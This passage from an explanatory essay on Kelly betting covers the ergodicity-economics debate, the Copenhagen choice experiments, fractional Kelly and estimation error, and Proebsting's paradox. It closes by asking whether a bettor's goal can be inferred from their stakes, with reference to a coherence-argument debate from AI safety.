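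Over many rounds, the average growth rate becomes almost certain, but the final amount of money becomes less certain. Suppose someone stakes 25% of their wealth on Peters's gamble each round. There is roughly a 70% chance that their average growth per round will be between −0.5% and 1.8% after 100 rounds, and between 0.5% and 0.7% after 10,000. But wealth at the top of the range is about 9 times as much as at the bottom after 100 rounds, and about 5 billion times as much after 10,000. Someone who cares only about the growth rate can ignore this widening gap, though it may matter to someone who plans to spend the money.

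### The reply from Doctor, Wakker and Wang

Peters wrote in a 2019 *Nature Physics* article that expected utility theory and its descendants "make an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, replied that the theory does not assume ergodicity. It ranks probability distributions, including those for a decision that one person makes only once. The expected utility of a gamble is a number for comparing options, and nobody has to receive it, either by living through many rounds or by sharing with copies of themselves in parallel universes. They add that Peters's own theory does need ergodicity, since he uses it to turn a time average into an expected value.

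Peters's critics are right about the logic, because none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms mentions time or repetition. Peters could still say that the axioms don't explain why anyone has one utility function rather than another. That is true, but leaving this open is not a mistake about averages.

Doctor and colleagues also attack the growth rate as a goal. Imagine someone with $10,000 who must choose between two processes that each last three rounds:

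- Process A divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, so they are sure to end up with a thousandth of a cent.
- Process B multiplies their wealth by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise divides it by 10²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

Process B gives a person a 99.97% chance of ending up with $10 million. But its rare disaster is so severe that wealth falls by an average of about 19 powers of ten per round, compared with 3 under process A. Someone who maximises the growth rate would therefore choose A, though almost nobody would want it.

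Process A does win in the long run, as the theorems imply. But the person would have to play nearly 7,000 rounds to have an even chance of being better off with A. By then, A would certainly have left them with far less than a cent, while B would still have an even chance of having multiplied their wealth by 10 in every round. A Kelly bettor would make the same absurd choice over three rounds, for the same reason they would give up a billion dollars to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin. The example therefore also counts against log utility, if log utility applies all the way down to zero.

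Peters and Gell-Mann had partly anticipated this objection. They wrote that their methods offer little insight into gambles that happen only once, such as a bet on a coin toss after which the player dies. But they considered such gambles very unusual, because the result of a gamble nearly always affects what a person can do next. For example, someone who loses their house can't bet it again.

Later opportunities matter, but expected utility theory can already take them into account through Mossin's derived utility. It is also unclear how many rounds a person needs before the time average becomes the right guide. Doctor and colleagues also point out that people don't just want to be as rich as possible at the end of their lives. They need more money in some years than in others, for example while raising children, and want to avoid large temporary falls in income. A single growth rate can't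 capture these needs and preferences.

### The Copenhagen experiment

Peters and Adamou also present their theory as predicting that the same person will be roughly risk-neutral when winnings add and will choose like a Kelly bettor when winnings multiply. Finding this pattern would be surprising if each person applied one fixed utility function to every gamble, but it wouldn't show that people ought to choose this way.

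Meder, Rabe and colleagues tested the prediction on 18 people in Copenhagen, who made their choices inside a brain scanner (*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, 2019). Peters wrote in *The Copenhagen experiment* that he had no part in designing or running the study.

Each participant came in on two days and started each day with 1,000 kroner, about $155. They first watched a series of nine images change their balance. On one day, each image added or removed a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner. On the other, each image multiplied the balance by a fixed factor, from roughly a half to roughly two. The experimenters gave the same instructions on both days and didn't mention the difference. This stage was partly meant to teach participants what each image did, because they then made 312 choices a day between pairs of images. Each pair was a gamble with an equal chance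 of either image's effect. Participants didn't see the results while they were choosing. At the end of the day, the computer picked ten of the gambles they had chosen and applied the outcomes to their balance.

Meder and colleagues used these choices to estimate relative risk aversion separately for each day. Peters's theory predicts 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day. The most likely values for the group were 0.15 and 1.15. The average increase was 1.00, with a 95% credible interval from 0.83 to 1.17, and every participant was more risk-averse on the multiplicative day.

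A simpler comparison supports only half of the prediction. In 25 of the 312 choices, someone with linear utility and someone with log utility would pick different gambles. On the multiplicative day, participants picked the log-utility gamble 72% of the time. On the additive day, they still picked it 49% of the time, although someone with linear utility would avoid it.

Doctor and colleagues criticised an early version of the study. Multiplicative changes are harder to work out than additive ones, and people tend to be more cautious when they are unsure of the probabilities or find a calculation difficult. This alone could make them look more risk-averse on the multiplicative day. Limits on the participants' final balances also meant that the changes weren't purely additive or multiplicative.

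The critics' main objection is that Meder and colleagues treated each choice as if it were the only one. Participants were paid only at the end of the day, so an expected utility maximiser would think about the final balance. Suppose a participant has log utility for that balance. On the multiplicative day, each chosen gamble adds a separate term to the logarithm, so their choices show a relative risk aversion of 1. On the additive day, suppose they have 1,000 kroner and can count on another 900 from the other gambles. Their utility is then ln(w + 900), and their choices show a relative risk aversion of 1,000/1,900, or about 0.53. One fixed utility function can therefore produce a shift in the direction Peters predicts, though in this example only about half as large.

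The definition of a participant's wealth also matters. Someone with 50,000 kroner in the bank would be almost risk-neutral on both days if they had log utility for all their money, or if they wanted their total wealth to grow as fast as possible, because the game could change that total only slightly. So the caution on the multiplicative day fits Peters's theory only if people treat the game as separate from the rest of their money. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) specify that participants came close to maximising the growth of their "in-game wealth" in the journal version of the study, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*.

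### Later experiments

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, compared people who chose with and without time pressure. Time pressure made no difference when changes to wealth were additive, but when they were multiplicative, those under pressure were more likely to pick the option with the higher growth rate. If this holds up, the preference for growth is intuitive rather than calculated, which makes it harder to attribute to participants working out their final balance many gambles ahead.

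The largest test so far is a replication in Copenhagen, reported in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026). The researchers preregistered their design and analysis and changed several features that critics had objected to. Participants could always see their current balance, and each choice changed it immediately. They made 160 choices in an additive session and 160 in a multiplicative one, and their pay depended on their final balances.

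Skjold and colleagues planned to stop recruiting once they had at least 50 usable participants and a Bayes factor above 10, meaning the data were more than ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under its rival. They recruited 68 people, excluded 10, mostly for failing to learn the images well enough, and reached the threshold with the remaining 58. The result favoured Peters's theory over a model in which each person has the same risk aversion in both sessions.

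This is much better evidence than the original 18 participants provided, but it isn't independent. Peters and Oliver Hulme, who led the first experiment, are two of the five authors. They also acknowledge that their rival model is one interpretation of expected utility theory. Since pay still depended on the final balance, a participant with log utility who expected to win more in later rounds could again look less cautious in the additive session. Few people could work this out in the 2.2 seconds they had for each choice, but participants might still feel freer to take a risk when they expect to win the money back.

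## Fractional Kelly betting

The long debate over the Kelly rule is about whether people should stake exactly what it recommends, and many who use the rule don't. They work out the Kelly stake and then bet a fixed share c of it, such as half. This is called fractional Kelly. On the 60% coin, where the Kelly stake is 20% of wealth, a half Kelly bettor (c = ½) with $100 stakes $10 on the first flip.

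### How much growth a smaller stake costs

Half Kelly roughly halves the swings in the logarithm of wealth but reduces growth by only about a quarter. If an unlucky 54 of 100 flips land heads, the full Kelly bettor turns $100 into $66 and the half Kelly bettor turns it into $135. With a lucky 66 heads, the full Kelly bettor finishes with about $8,531 and the half Kelly bettor with about $1,500.

An approximation for small bets explains the figure of a quarter. Let X be the profit on each dollar staked, m its average, and s² the average of X². When fX is small, ln(1 + fX) is close to fX − f²X²/2, so the growth rate is

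g(f) ≈ m·f − s²·f²/2

This is a parabola. It peaks at f = m/s², where its height is m²/(2s²). Staking c times that amount gives

g ≈ (2c − c²) × the maximum growth rate

For the coin, m = 0.2 and s² = 1, so the approximation puts the peak at 20%, exactly where the Kelly formula does. It is also accurate at most other stakes:

| Share of the Kelly stake | Stake | Growth rate per bet | Share of the maximum | 2c − c² |
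|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 5% | 0.0088 | 43% | 44% |
| ½ | 10% | 0.0150 | 75% | 75% |
| ¾ | 15% | 0.0188 | 94% | 94% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.0201 | 100% | 100% |
| 1½ | 30% | 0.0147 | 73% | 75% |
| 2 | 40% | −0.0024 | −12% | 0% |

In the quadratic approximation, halving the Kelly stake reduces the growth rate by a quarter, while doubling it eliminates growth. The reduction is proportional to the square of the distance from the Kelly stake, and doubling moves the stake twice as far as halving does. The true growth rate at large stakes is slightly lower than the approximation, because the logarithm of what remains after a loss falls without limit as the stake approaches 100%. Wealth therefore grows slightly more slowly with a 30% stake than with a 10% stake, although both are equally far from the Kelly stake.

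*Optimal Betting* (2025) derives several versions of fractional Kelly by adding a correction from the central limit theorem to Kelly's argument from the law of large numbers. It proves that the variance of log wealth keeps rising with the stake, even after the growth rate has started to fall. Staking more than the Kelly amount therefore increases risk and reduces growth, while staking less gives up some growth for lower risk.

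The approximation can be far off for large bets. Ziemba and MacLean describe an investment by the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai that had an 80% chance of at least doubling his money, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. If the first outcome exactly doubles the money, the Kelly stake is 97.5% of wealth, and betting half of that gives only 61% of the maximum growth rate. Pabrai invested 10%, and Ziemba and MacLean think a stake far below 97.5% was sensible because he had other opportunities and might have misjudged the probabilities.

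### The chance of ever losing half

Thorp writes that gamblers are greatly concerned with how likely their wealth is ever to fall to a given fraction of what they started with. He answered questions like this with a formula that Howard Tucker showed him in 1974, which gives the probability that a Brownian motion (a continuous random path) crosses a straight line.

Suppose the logarithm of wealth moves continuously, with an average rise of μ and a variance of σ² per unit of time. If there is no time limit, Tucker's formula makes the chance of ever falling to a share x of starting wealth

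x^(2μ/σ²)

Let G be the maximum growth rate. A bettor who stakes c times the Kelly amount has μ = (2c − c²)·G. The variance is 2c²·G, because at full Kelly it is twice the growth rate and it rises with the square of the stake. Dividing 2μ by σ² leaves 2/c − 1, so the chance is

x^(2/c − 1)

At full Kelly this is simply x, so the bettor has a 50% chance of losing half their money at some point and a 10% chance of losing nine tenths of it. At half Kelly it is x³, which makes these chances 12.5% and 0.1%. The same reasoning gives the chance of doubling the starting money before losing half of it:

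| Share of the Kelly stake | Chance of ever halving | Chance of doubling before halving |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 0.8% | 99% |
| ½ | 12.5% | 89% |
| ¾ | 31% | 76% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 1½ | 79% | 56% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |

Coin flips change wealth in jumps, so the formula is not exact for them. For a full Kelly bettor, the theorem about expected ratios puts limits on the true chance of halving. Suppose a rival keeps $100 in cash, and the game stops the first time the Kelly bettor has $50 or less. The rival then has between 2 and 2.5 times as much as the bettor, because one tail can't take the bettor from above $50 to below $40. If the bettor never falls to $50, their wealth grows without limit and the ratio of the rival's wealth to theirs goes to zero. The expected ratio is 1, so the chance of halving must be between 40% and 50%. A similar calculation for half Kelly gives between 9% and 12%.

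These are the chances of falling below the starting point, not below the highest wealth reached so far. Someone who bets forever is certain to lose at least half of their peak wealth at some point. On the 60% coin, four tails in a row are enough to cause such a loss at full Kelly, and seven at half Kelly.

A bettor can stake less than the Kelly amount and still be almost as likely to reach a modest target. In one of Thorp's examples, a coin lands heads 51% of the time and the bettor has 10,000 flips to double their money. The chance of success is 92.1% with the Kelly stake of 2% and 91.4% with a stake of 1.17%. By the formula above, the smaller stake also cuts the chance of ever losing half the starting money from 50% to about 19%.

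### Simulated bettors and investors

A simulation of 700 bets, which Ziemba first published with Donald Hausch and included in his reply to Samuelson, illustrates these trade-offs. Each bettor starts with $1,000. The bets range from even money with a 57% chance of winning, where the Kelly stake is 14% of wealth, to 5 to 1 with a 19% chance, where it is 2.8%. Over 1,000 runs, the half Kelly bettor finished with more than $1,000 in 954 and the full Kelly bettor in 870. The median final wealth was $8,043 for half Kelly and $17,269 for full Kelly.

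MacLean, Thorp, Zhao and Ziemba repeated the experiment in 2011 with more fractions and 2,000 runs:

| Share of the Kelly stake | Worst result | Average | Above $1,000 | Above $10,000 | Above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | $524,195 | 88% | 59% | 24% |
| ¾ | $56 | $70,991 | 93% | 59% | 14% |
| ½ | $111 | $19,005 | 97% | 46% | 2.5% |
| ¼ | $513 | $4,339 | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| ⅛ | $587 | $2,072 | 99% | 0% | 0% |

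A bettor who mainly wanted to pass $10,000 would have done as well with three quarters of the Kelly stake as with the full stake. The full Kelly bettor's advantage is in the very large results, which make the average unreliable. In theory, the average should be about $311,000, but in the original 1,000 runs it was $48,135.

Ziemba and MacLean report another simulation with an investor who divides $1,000 between American shares and Treasury bills for 40 years. The shares return 10.2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20.3%, and the bills return a steady 3.9%. The continuous-time Kelly formula puts 153% of wealth in shares, which means borrowing. With 80% in shares, about half the Kelly amount, the investor finished ahead in 2,996 of 3,000 runs, and the worst result was $701. At slightly more than full Kelly, they finished ahead in 2,779 runs, but the worst result was a debt of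 $133,456. At 1.57 times Kelly, they finished ahead in only 1,875 runs, and the worst debt was more than $100 million.

A true Kelly bettor would not risk these debts. The formula assumes that the investor can adjust their holdings continuously, selling as prices fall, but the simulated investor adjusts only once a year. An investor who has borrowed to buy shares can then lose more than their entire wealth in a bad year, and a log utility maximiser would refuse any chance of that. The simulation is still a fair warning to investors who use the formula but cannot trade in time.

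### Half Kelly as greater risk aversion

Someone might bet only half the Kelly stake because they are more risk-averse than a person with log utility. In continuous time, fractional Kelly betting corresponds exactly to this greater risk aversion.

Suppose an investor keeps a constant fraction f of their wealth in an asset whose price follows a lognormal process, and the rest in cash that earns nothing. Now let m and s² be the asset's average return and variance per unit of time. After a time T, the logarithm of their wealth is normally distributed, with an average gain of (m·f − s²·f²/2)·T and a variance of s²·f²·T. Working out the expected power utility of this wealth, with relative risk aversion γ, gives a certainty equivalent of

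W₀ · exp[(m·f − γ·s²·f²/2)·T]

where W₀ is the starting wealth. The exponent is largest when

f = m/(γ·s²)

With log utility, γ = 1 and f = m/s², which is the Kelly stake. An investor with any other power utility should stake 1/γ times the Kelly stake, whatever the value of T. Half Kelly is therefore optimal for γ = 2, where utility is −1/w, and quarter Kelly for γ = 4. Ziemba and MacLean cite an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes ran the endowment of King's College, Cambridge, at about 80% of Kelly, which corresponds to γ = 1.25.

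For a coin, the match is only approximate. At γ = 2, the formula for power utility gives a stake of 10.1%, and half Kelly gives 10%. The match is looser for Samuelson's stock, which either quadruples or loses three quarters of its value. Harriet, with γ = 2, puts in 22% of her wealth, while half of Dick's Kelly stake would be 25%.

Ziemba and MacLean note that Thorp found the approximation can be very poor, as Pabrai's investment illustrates. An investor with γ = 2 should have invested about 80% of their wealth, compared with 49% at half Kelly, because the risk of losing everything was so small that even a cautious investor would accept a large stake. Someone who always bets half Kelly therefore behaves like a person with utility −1/w only when the possible gains and losses are small compared with their wealth.

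### Half Kelly as trust in the market

A bettor with ordinary log utility could also stake half the Kelly amount because they don't fully trust their own probability. The odds reflect the beliefs of other people, who may know something the bettor doesn't. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that, for a bet with two outcomes, fractional Kelly is the same as moving your probability part of the way towards the market's and then betting the full Kelly amount.

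In a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay $1 if an event happens. Odds of b to 1 are equivalent to a ticket price of π = 1/(1 + b), which is also the probability that the odds imply. For a bettor who thinks the probability is p, the Kelly formula becomes

f = (p − π)/(1 − π)

Now suppose that they give their own view a weight of c and the market's a weight of 1 − c. Their new probability is cp + (1 − c)π, which exceeds π by c(p − π). Putting this into the formula gives

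f = c·(p − π)/(1 − π)

which is c times the original stake. On the 60% coin at even odds, the market's probability is 50%. A bettor who gives both views equal weight settles on 55%, for which the full Kelly stake is 10%.

The equivalence also holds for a horse race with any number of horses, if the track keeps none of the money. In the earlier example, the bettor thought the chances were 50%, 30% and 20%, while the odds implied 25%, 25% and 50%. The midpoints are 37.5%, 27.5% and 35%. Betting $100 in those proportions leaves the bettor with $150, $110 or $70, depending on which horse wins. A half Kelly bettor, who bets $50 on the race by the Kelly rule and keeps $50 in cash, ends up with the same amounts.

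To decide how much weight to give the market, Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest treating each opinion as the result of a number of trials. If the bettor's view rests on t trials and the market's on t′, the bettor's own view should get weight t/(t + t′), at least for a standard kind of prior belief. So half Kelly suits someone who thinks they know as much as the market. If every trader were fully rational and knew that the others were too, the price would already reflect everything any of them knew, and nobody should bet at all. But a bettor who has already taken the odds into account to reach 60% should stake the full Kelly stake of 20%, since moving towards the market again would count the same evidence twice.

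Betting a fraction of the Kelly amount also reduces a bettor's influence on the market price. A half Kelly bettor with $100 bets exactly as a full Kelly bettor with $50 would, so they have half the influence of a full Kelly bettor with $100. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market in which 100 people each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount. After 150 rounds, money was spread much more evenly between good and bad forecasters than it would have been under full Kelly. Recent results had too much effect on the price, so it stayed volatile even as the observed frequency of the event settled near 50%.

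Caution about money and doubt about one's own judgement can therefore lead to almost the same stake on an ordinary bet, so the stake alone may not reveal which reason a bettor has.

### When the edge is an estimate

In practice, bettors have to estimate their probability of winning. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) recommends fractional Kelly as protection against overestimating it. In the paper's example, a bettor who believes a coin has a 52% chance of heads stakes two thirds of the Kelly amount, or 2.67% of wealth instead of 4%. If the true chance is only 51%, full Kelly stakes twice the right amount and produces no growth, while the two-thirds stake still achieves 89% of the maximum growth rate.

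But being unsure about the probability isn't always a reason to bet less. Suppose the bettor thinks the coin is equally likely to have a 50% or a 70% chance of heads. For the next flip, the chance of heads is 60%, and expected log wealth depends only on that figure, so they should stake the full 20%. The forum post *Never Go Full Kelly* argues that even symmetric uncertainty calls for a smaller stake, because staking too much does more damage than staking too little. This is wrong if 60% is the bettor's judgement after taking everything into account.

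It is right if 60% is a raw estimate from a limited amount of data. Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal betting under parameter uncertainty*, show that bettors should shrink their stakes in this case, and found that doing so improved results both in simulations and on data from tennis betting. A short calculation shows roughly how far to shrink. Let f be the right stake, and suppose the bettor's estimate of it has an error that averages zero and has variance v. If they stake a share k of the estimate, the average growth they lose is, for small bets, proportional to

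(1 − k)²·f² + k²·v

The first term is the cost of deliberately staking less, and the second is the cost of the error. Their sum is smallest when

k = f²/(f² + v)

If the bettor estimates the chance of heads from 100 flips of the 60% coin, the estimated stake has a standard error of about 9.8 percentage points. The formula gives k = 0.81, so the bettor should bet about four fifths of the stake the Kelly rule gives.

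But this calculation uses the true stake of 20%, which the bettor doesn't know. If they use their estimate instead, they will shrink their stake too little whenever luck has made the coin look better than it is. To avoid this, they need some idea of how large an edge such coins usually have.

Suppose the coin comes from a batch whose chances of heads vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and 60% of the bettor's test flips land heads. The best estimate lies somewhere between 50% and 60%, depending on the number of flips:

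| Test flips | Best estimate | Stake | Share of the raw Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 52% | 4% | 20% |
| 100 | 55% | 10% | 50% |
| 400 | 58% | 16% | 80% |

When a bettor estimates a coin's edge from 100 flips, the typical error is as large as the typical edge, so the bettor should halve the observed edge and stake half the raw Kelly amount. This smaller stake is the full Kelly bet for the corrected probability, so someone who has already corrected their estimate doesn't need to halve the stake again for this reason.

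Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, reaches a similar limit for investors who search past prices for profitable strategies. The more strategies they try, the more likely it is that the best one only looks good by luck. Li defines an information budget, which investors use up by fitting models and testing strategies. Its size depends on the amount of data and the strength of any real pattern. Investors who have used a share u of the budget should stake at most 1/(1 + u) of the Kelly amount, so those who have used all of it should stake at most half. The result depends on five constants that investors must declare rather than estimate from data, so it makes their assumptions explicit but does not show whether those assumptions are right.

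There is no agreed way to choose the amount of shrinkage. *Modified Kelly Criteria*, a study of sports betting, found that the stake could differ markedly depending on how the bettor measures the loss from a mistake, though it was below the original Kelly stake in every case examined. Notes by the statistician Morse also point out that averaging one's own probability with the bookmaker's doesn't remove the uncertainty, since the bettor still has to choose the weights.

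The problem is worse for investors with many assets, because they have to estimate average returns, variances and covariances. Ziemba and MacLean report that, for an investor with log utility, errors in average returns do about 100 times as much damage as errors in covariances, and errors in variances do about three times as much.

*Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) calls the loss from estimation errors "still an open issue" and proposes an alternative to betting less. In a model where the price can move to only two values at each step, it proves that adding a European option (a contract to buy or sell at a set price on a set date) makes the best Kelly strategy robust to such errors. It also shows that a suitable mixture of two Kelly portfolios is robust in the long term. It is less clear whether the first result would hold in a market where prices can move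 by any amount.

### Proebsting's paradox

All these calculations assume that the bettor makes one decision about each event. In an email to Thorp, the computer scientist Todd Proebsting described what can happen if the odds change before the result is known. Thorp published the puzzle in 2008, and *Subtle price discrimination and surplus extraction under uncertainty* (Zambrano, 2014) analyses it in detail.

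A bettor with $100 thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening. Someone offers odds of 2 to 1, so the Kelly bettor stakes $25. If the odds had been 5 to 1, they would have staked $40. Now suppose that they have already staked $25 at 2 to 1 when someone offers 5 to 1 on the same event. If they stake another x dollars, they will have 75 − x if they lose and 150 + 5x if they win. Expected log wealth is highest when

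1/(75 − x) = 5/(150 + 5x)

which gives x = $22.50. They have now staked $47.50 in total, more than the $40 they would have staked if all of it had been at the better odds.

The bettor stakes more despite the worse average odds because the first bet is already made, and only the new odds matter for the next dollar. The new odds have also made the first bet a liability. It will win $50 or lose $25, and the bettor could get the same result by giving up $12.50 in cash and staking $12.50 at 5 to 1. This puts them in the same position as someone who has $87.50 and no bet. The Kelly stake for that person is 40%, or $35, which leaves them with $52.50 if they lose and $262.50 if they win, the same amounts that the original bettor ends up with.

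The bettor has lost $12.50 in market value and staked the usual share of what is left, so they haven't become bolder. They would have done better to wait for the 5 to 1 odds, but this only shows that they didn't foresee the offer. A Kelly bettor who thought the offer had at least a 50% chance of coming would not have bet at 2 to 1.

Thorp extended the puzzle to a series of offers with doubling odds (2 to 1, 4 to 1, 8 to 1 and so on). At each offer, the Kelly bettor stakes a quarter of the money they would still have after a loss. After ten offers, they have a 50% chance of finishing with $5.63 and a 50% chance of finishing with about $5,767, which gives a certainty equivalent of $180. If the offers never stop, the amount they would keep after a loss shrinks towards zero. This seems to contradict the idea that the Kelly rule prevents ruin, but they would still have something left after any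 finite number of offers, and each offer makes the position more valuable to them.

Zambrano proves that anyone who maximises the expected value of a smooth, strictly concave utility function will also stake more in total if the 2 to 1 offer comes before the 5 to 1 offer, so the paradox doesn't count against log utility in particular. It also affects half Kelly bettors. Treating half Kelly as a belief halfway between the bettor's and the market's, Zambrano finds that the total stake is 25% of wealth if the 2 to 1 offer comes first and 20% if the 5 to 1 offer does.

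A bookmaker could exploit this by offering excellent odds only to people who first bet a lot on worse terms. In one scheme of the kind Zambrano describes, a Kelly bettor with $100 chooses to stake $90 on an event they think has a 50% chance. They finish with about $1,020 or $10, a gamble they value only as much as a certain $101. If they could stake any amount at the same average odds, about 10 to 1, they would stake only $45.

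However, if the bettor's estimate of 50% is correct, the bookmaker loses about $415 on average. The bookmaker profits only if the true chance is below about 9%, so the bettor should ask why anyone would offer such good terms. A shareholder who buys more of a company each time its price falls should ask a similar question. The shares are a better bargain at the lower price if the original estimate of their value was right, but the fall may be evidence that the estimate was wrong.

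A half Kelly bettor gives some weight to this evidence, but not enough to limit the stake. If they start with a probability of 50% and give the odds half the weight, their probability never falls below 25%, however long the odds become. Zambrano shows that they would be safer averaging the logarithms of the two probabilities, because their estimate then falls towards zero as the odds lengthen. With the same starting probability and equal weights, they would never stake more than about 19% of their wealth on a single event, whatever series of offers they received.

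## Whether a Kelly bettor has a legible goal

A half Kelly bettor who stakes $10 of their $100 on the 60% coin may be cautious about money, or may half trust the odds. Someone watching can't tell which from that one stake. They could learn more from a longer series of bets, but it isn't obvious how much bets can ever reveal about what a bettor wants.

### What "legible" means

"Legible goal" has no standard definition. Here it means a goal that an observer can state simply, infer from an agent's behaviour and use to predict the agent's further choices.

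SimonM used a similar phrase in *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility*, where he argued that Kelly betting is about repeated bets. He then asked why repetition matters, given that Mossin's result lets some people treat a long series as separate single bets. He answered that "legible utilities need to handle the multi-period nature of the world". He had no real sense of his own utility function, but he knew that he wanted to be able to repeat his actions without risking ruin.

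Here, people are trying to read their own utility functions. In a footnote to "Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility", Demski wrote that he first took this answer for "waffling and excuses", but on reflection entirely agreed with it. If a Kelly bettor's way of handling the risk of ruin seems sane to people who can't see their own utility function, they can still infer that it is closer to logarithmic than to linear. This is only a rough measurement.

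### One quantity and one function

To predict what a Kelly bettor will do, an observer seems to need only the bettor's wealth, the bets on offer and one function, ln w. If the bettor has $100, the observer can predict a stake of $20 on the 60% coin, $40 on a 70% coin and $4 on the loaded die that pays 5 to 1. The observer can also predict that the bettor will never risk the whole $100, whatever the prize. By the working definition, this goal seems very legible.

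The observer can also ignore a Kelly bettor's future bets, but not those of most other bettors. If heads on the 60% coin leads to a second bet on a 90% coin, as in an earlier example, someone with square-root utility stakes 57.4% on the first flip instead of 38.5%. An observer who didn't know about the second coin would infer a relative risk aversion (γ) of 0.31, when the true figure is 0.5. A bettor with γ = 2 would stake only 4.6%, and the observer would infer a γ of 4.4. The observer would be right about the Kelly bettor, who stakes 20% with or without the second coin. So log utility does handle many periods unusually well, as SimonM wanted.

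The observer still has to watch the bettor at more than one level of wealth, because the agent with the bounded utility function w/(w + 100) bets almost exactly like a Kelly bettor when it has $100 but not when it has $10,000.

### "It wants money"

The simplest description of a Kelly bettor's goal is that they want money. This predicts every choice between sure sums, such as taking $103 over $102. It also predicts that the bettor will back heads rather than tails on the 60% coin if both pay even odds. A bettor with any other increasing utility function would make the same choices.

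An observer who knows only that a bettor prefers more money to less can't rule out any stake on heads. A bettor who maximises expected money bets all of it on the coin, while bettors with other power utilities stake anything from nearly everything to nearly nothing, depending on γ. A useful statement of the goal therefore has to include the bettor's attitude to risk.

A Kelly bettor's goal can also be described simply as finishing ahead of other bettors in the long run. This fits their choices on ordinary bets as well as maximising expected log wealth does. The two goals would lead to different choices on the strange bets that can ruin a Kelly bettor, but nobody is likely to offer those bets. An observer could therefore predict everything the bettor ever does without knowing which goal they have.

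### What a stake reveals about beliefs

The predictions so far depend on the observer knowing what the bettor believes about the coin. In practice, observers often have to infer both the bettor's beliefs and utility from the same bets. The figures in this subsection are worked examples based on the earlier formulas, not findings from a study.

Suppose a bettor stakes 10% of their wealth on heads at even odds. If they have power utility, the formula for their best stake rearranges to

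p/q = ((1 + f)/(1 − f))^γ

With f = 10%, the fraction in brackets is 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22. For every γ above zero, some belief explains the stake:

| Relative risk aversion γ | Belief about heads that explains a 10% stake |
|---|---|
| ½ | 52.5% |
| 1 (log utility) | 55% |
| 2.02 | 60% |
| 4 | 69.1% |

So a Kelly bettor who thinks the chance is 55% makes the same bet as a more cautious person who thinks it is 60%.

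Changing the odds helps to separate them. Here are the stakes of three bettors who all stake 10% at even odds. The third has log utility and a private belief of 60%, but moves halfway towards the probability that the odds imply:

| Odds | Log utility, belief fixed at 55% | γ = 2.02, belief fixed at 60% | Log utility, belief halfway between 60% and the market's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
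| 2 to 1 | 32.5% | 19.4% | 20% |
| 5 to 1 | 46% | 22.2% | 26% |

At 2 to 1, the first bettor is easy to distinguish from the other two. Those two are hard to tell apart until the odds get much longer, although one is cautious about money and the other doubts their own judgement.

The observer could also look for the odds at which each bettor stops betting. Anyone with a smooth utility curve will bet a little on heads whenever they think the bet is favourable, so these odds reveal the bettor's belief whatever their attitude to risk. The first bettor stops when the profit on each dollar falls to about 82 cents, which implies a belief of 55%. The other two stop at about 67 cents, which implies 60%.

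The method fails if the bettor has another interest in the result. Bernoulli's merchant pays 800 rubles for insurance that pays 10,000 if his ship sinks. An observer who didn't know that he owned the cargo would conclude that he expects at least eight ships in a hundred to sink. He actually expects five, but accepts the higher price to protect himself against losing the cargo.

An observer may also not know the bettor's bankroll. A $10 stake on the 60% coin fits a half Kelly bettor with $100, but also a full Kelly bettor who has $100 and counts only $50 of it as bankroll. The goal is legible only to an observer who knows the bettor's beliefs and what they count as wealth, or who can find these out by offering them a wide range of bets.

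### Where the logarithm comes from

Even an observer who has worked out the bettor's beliefs and bankroll knows only how the bettor values money in their present circumstances. Most people want money for what they can do with it, so its value to them can change when their circumstances do.

Suppose a collector wants to own as many paintings as possible, and each painting costs twice as much as the one before. Doubling the collector's money buys about one more painting, so they bet roughly like a Kelly bettor. But they are risk-neutral about paintings. If the dealer starts selling every painting at the same price, the collector will stake everything on the 60% coin. An observer who thought the collector simply had log utility for money will badly underestimate the bet.

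Rivals can have a similar effect. If a bettor wants the largest share of two people's combined wealth, the best stake depends on how the other person bets.

Demski once thought log utility might be a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that agents with very different final aims all have reason to pursue. If it were, an observer could have predicted Kelly betting without knowing anyone's final aims. Mossin's result changed Demski's mind. An observer who sees Kelly betting therefore can't tell whether the bets themselves led to it.

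### Does a utility function show that there is a goal?

So far, the observer has assumed that the bettor wants something, and has tried to find out what. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questions this assumption in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He disputes the argument that a highly intelligent AI system would obey the axioms of expected utility theory and must therefore pursue goals.

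Any agent counts as an expected utility maximiser, whatever it does. If we know what the agent would do after every possible history of events, we can define a utility function that gives 1 when it takes that action and 0 when it takes any other. The agent then gets the highest possible utility at every step. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Neither seems to want anything, and nobody can exploit either with a money pump. So fitting a utility function to an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent has a goal.

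This is correct, but the construction relies on letting utility depend on whole histories, including the agent's own actions. Shah notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can be more interesting when outcomes are states of the world at a particular time. A utility function of final wealth is more restrictive still. Many of Haghani and Dewey's players bet on tails at even odds. If they believed the coin favoured heads, no increasing utility function of final wealth fits those bets, although Shah's construction does. An observer therefore learns something from finding that ln w fits someone's bets.

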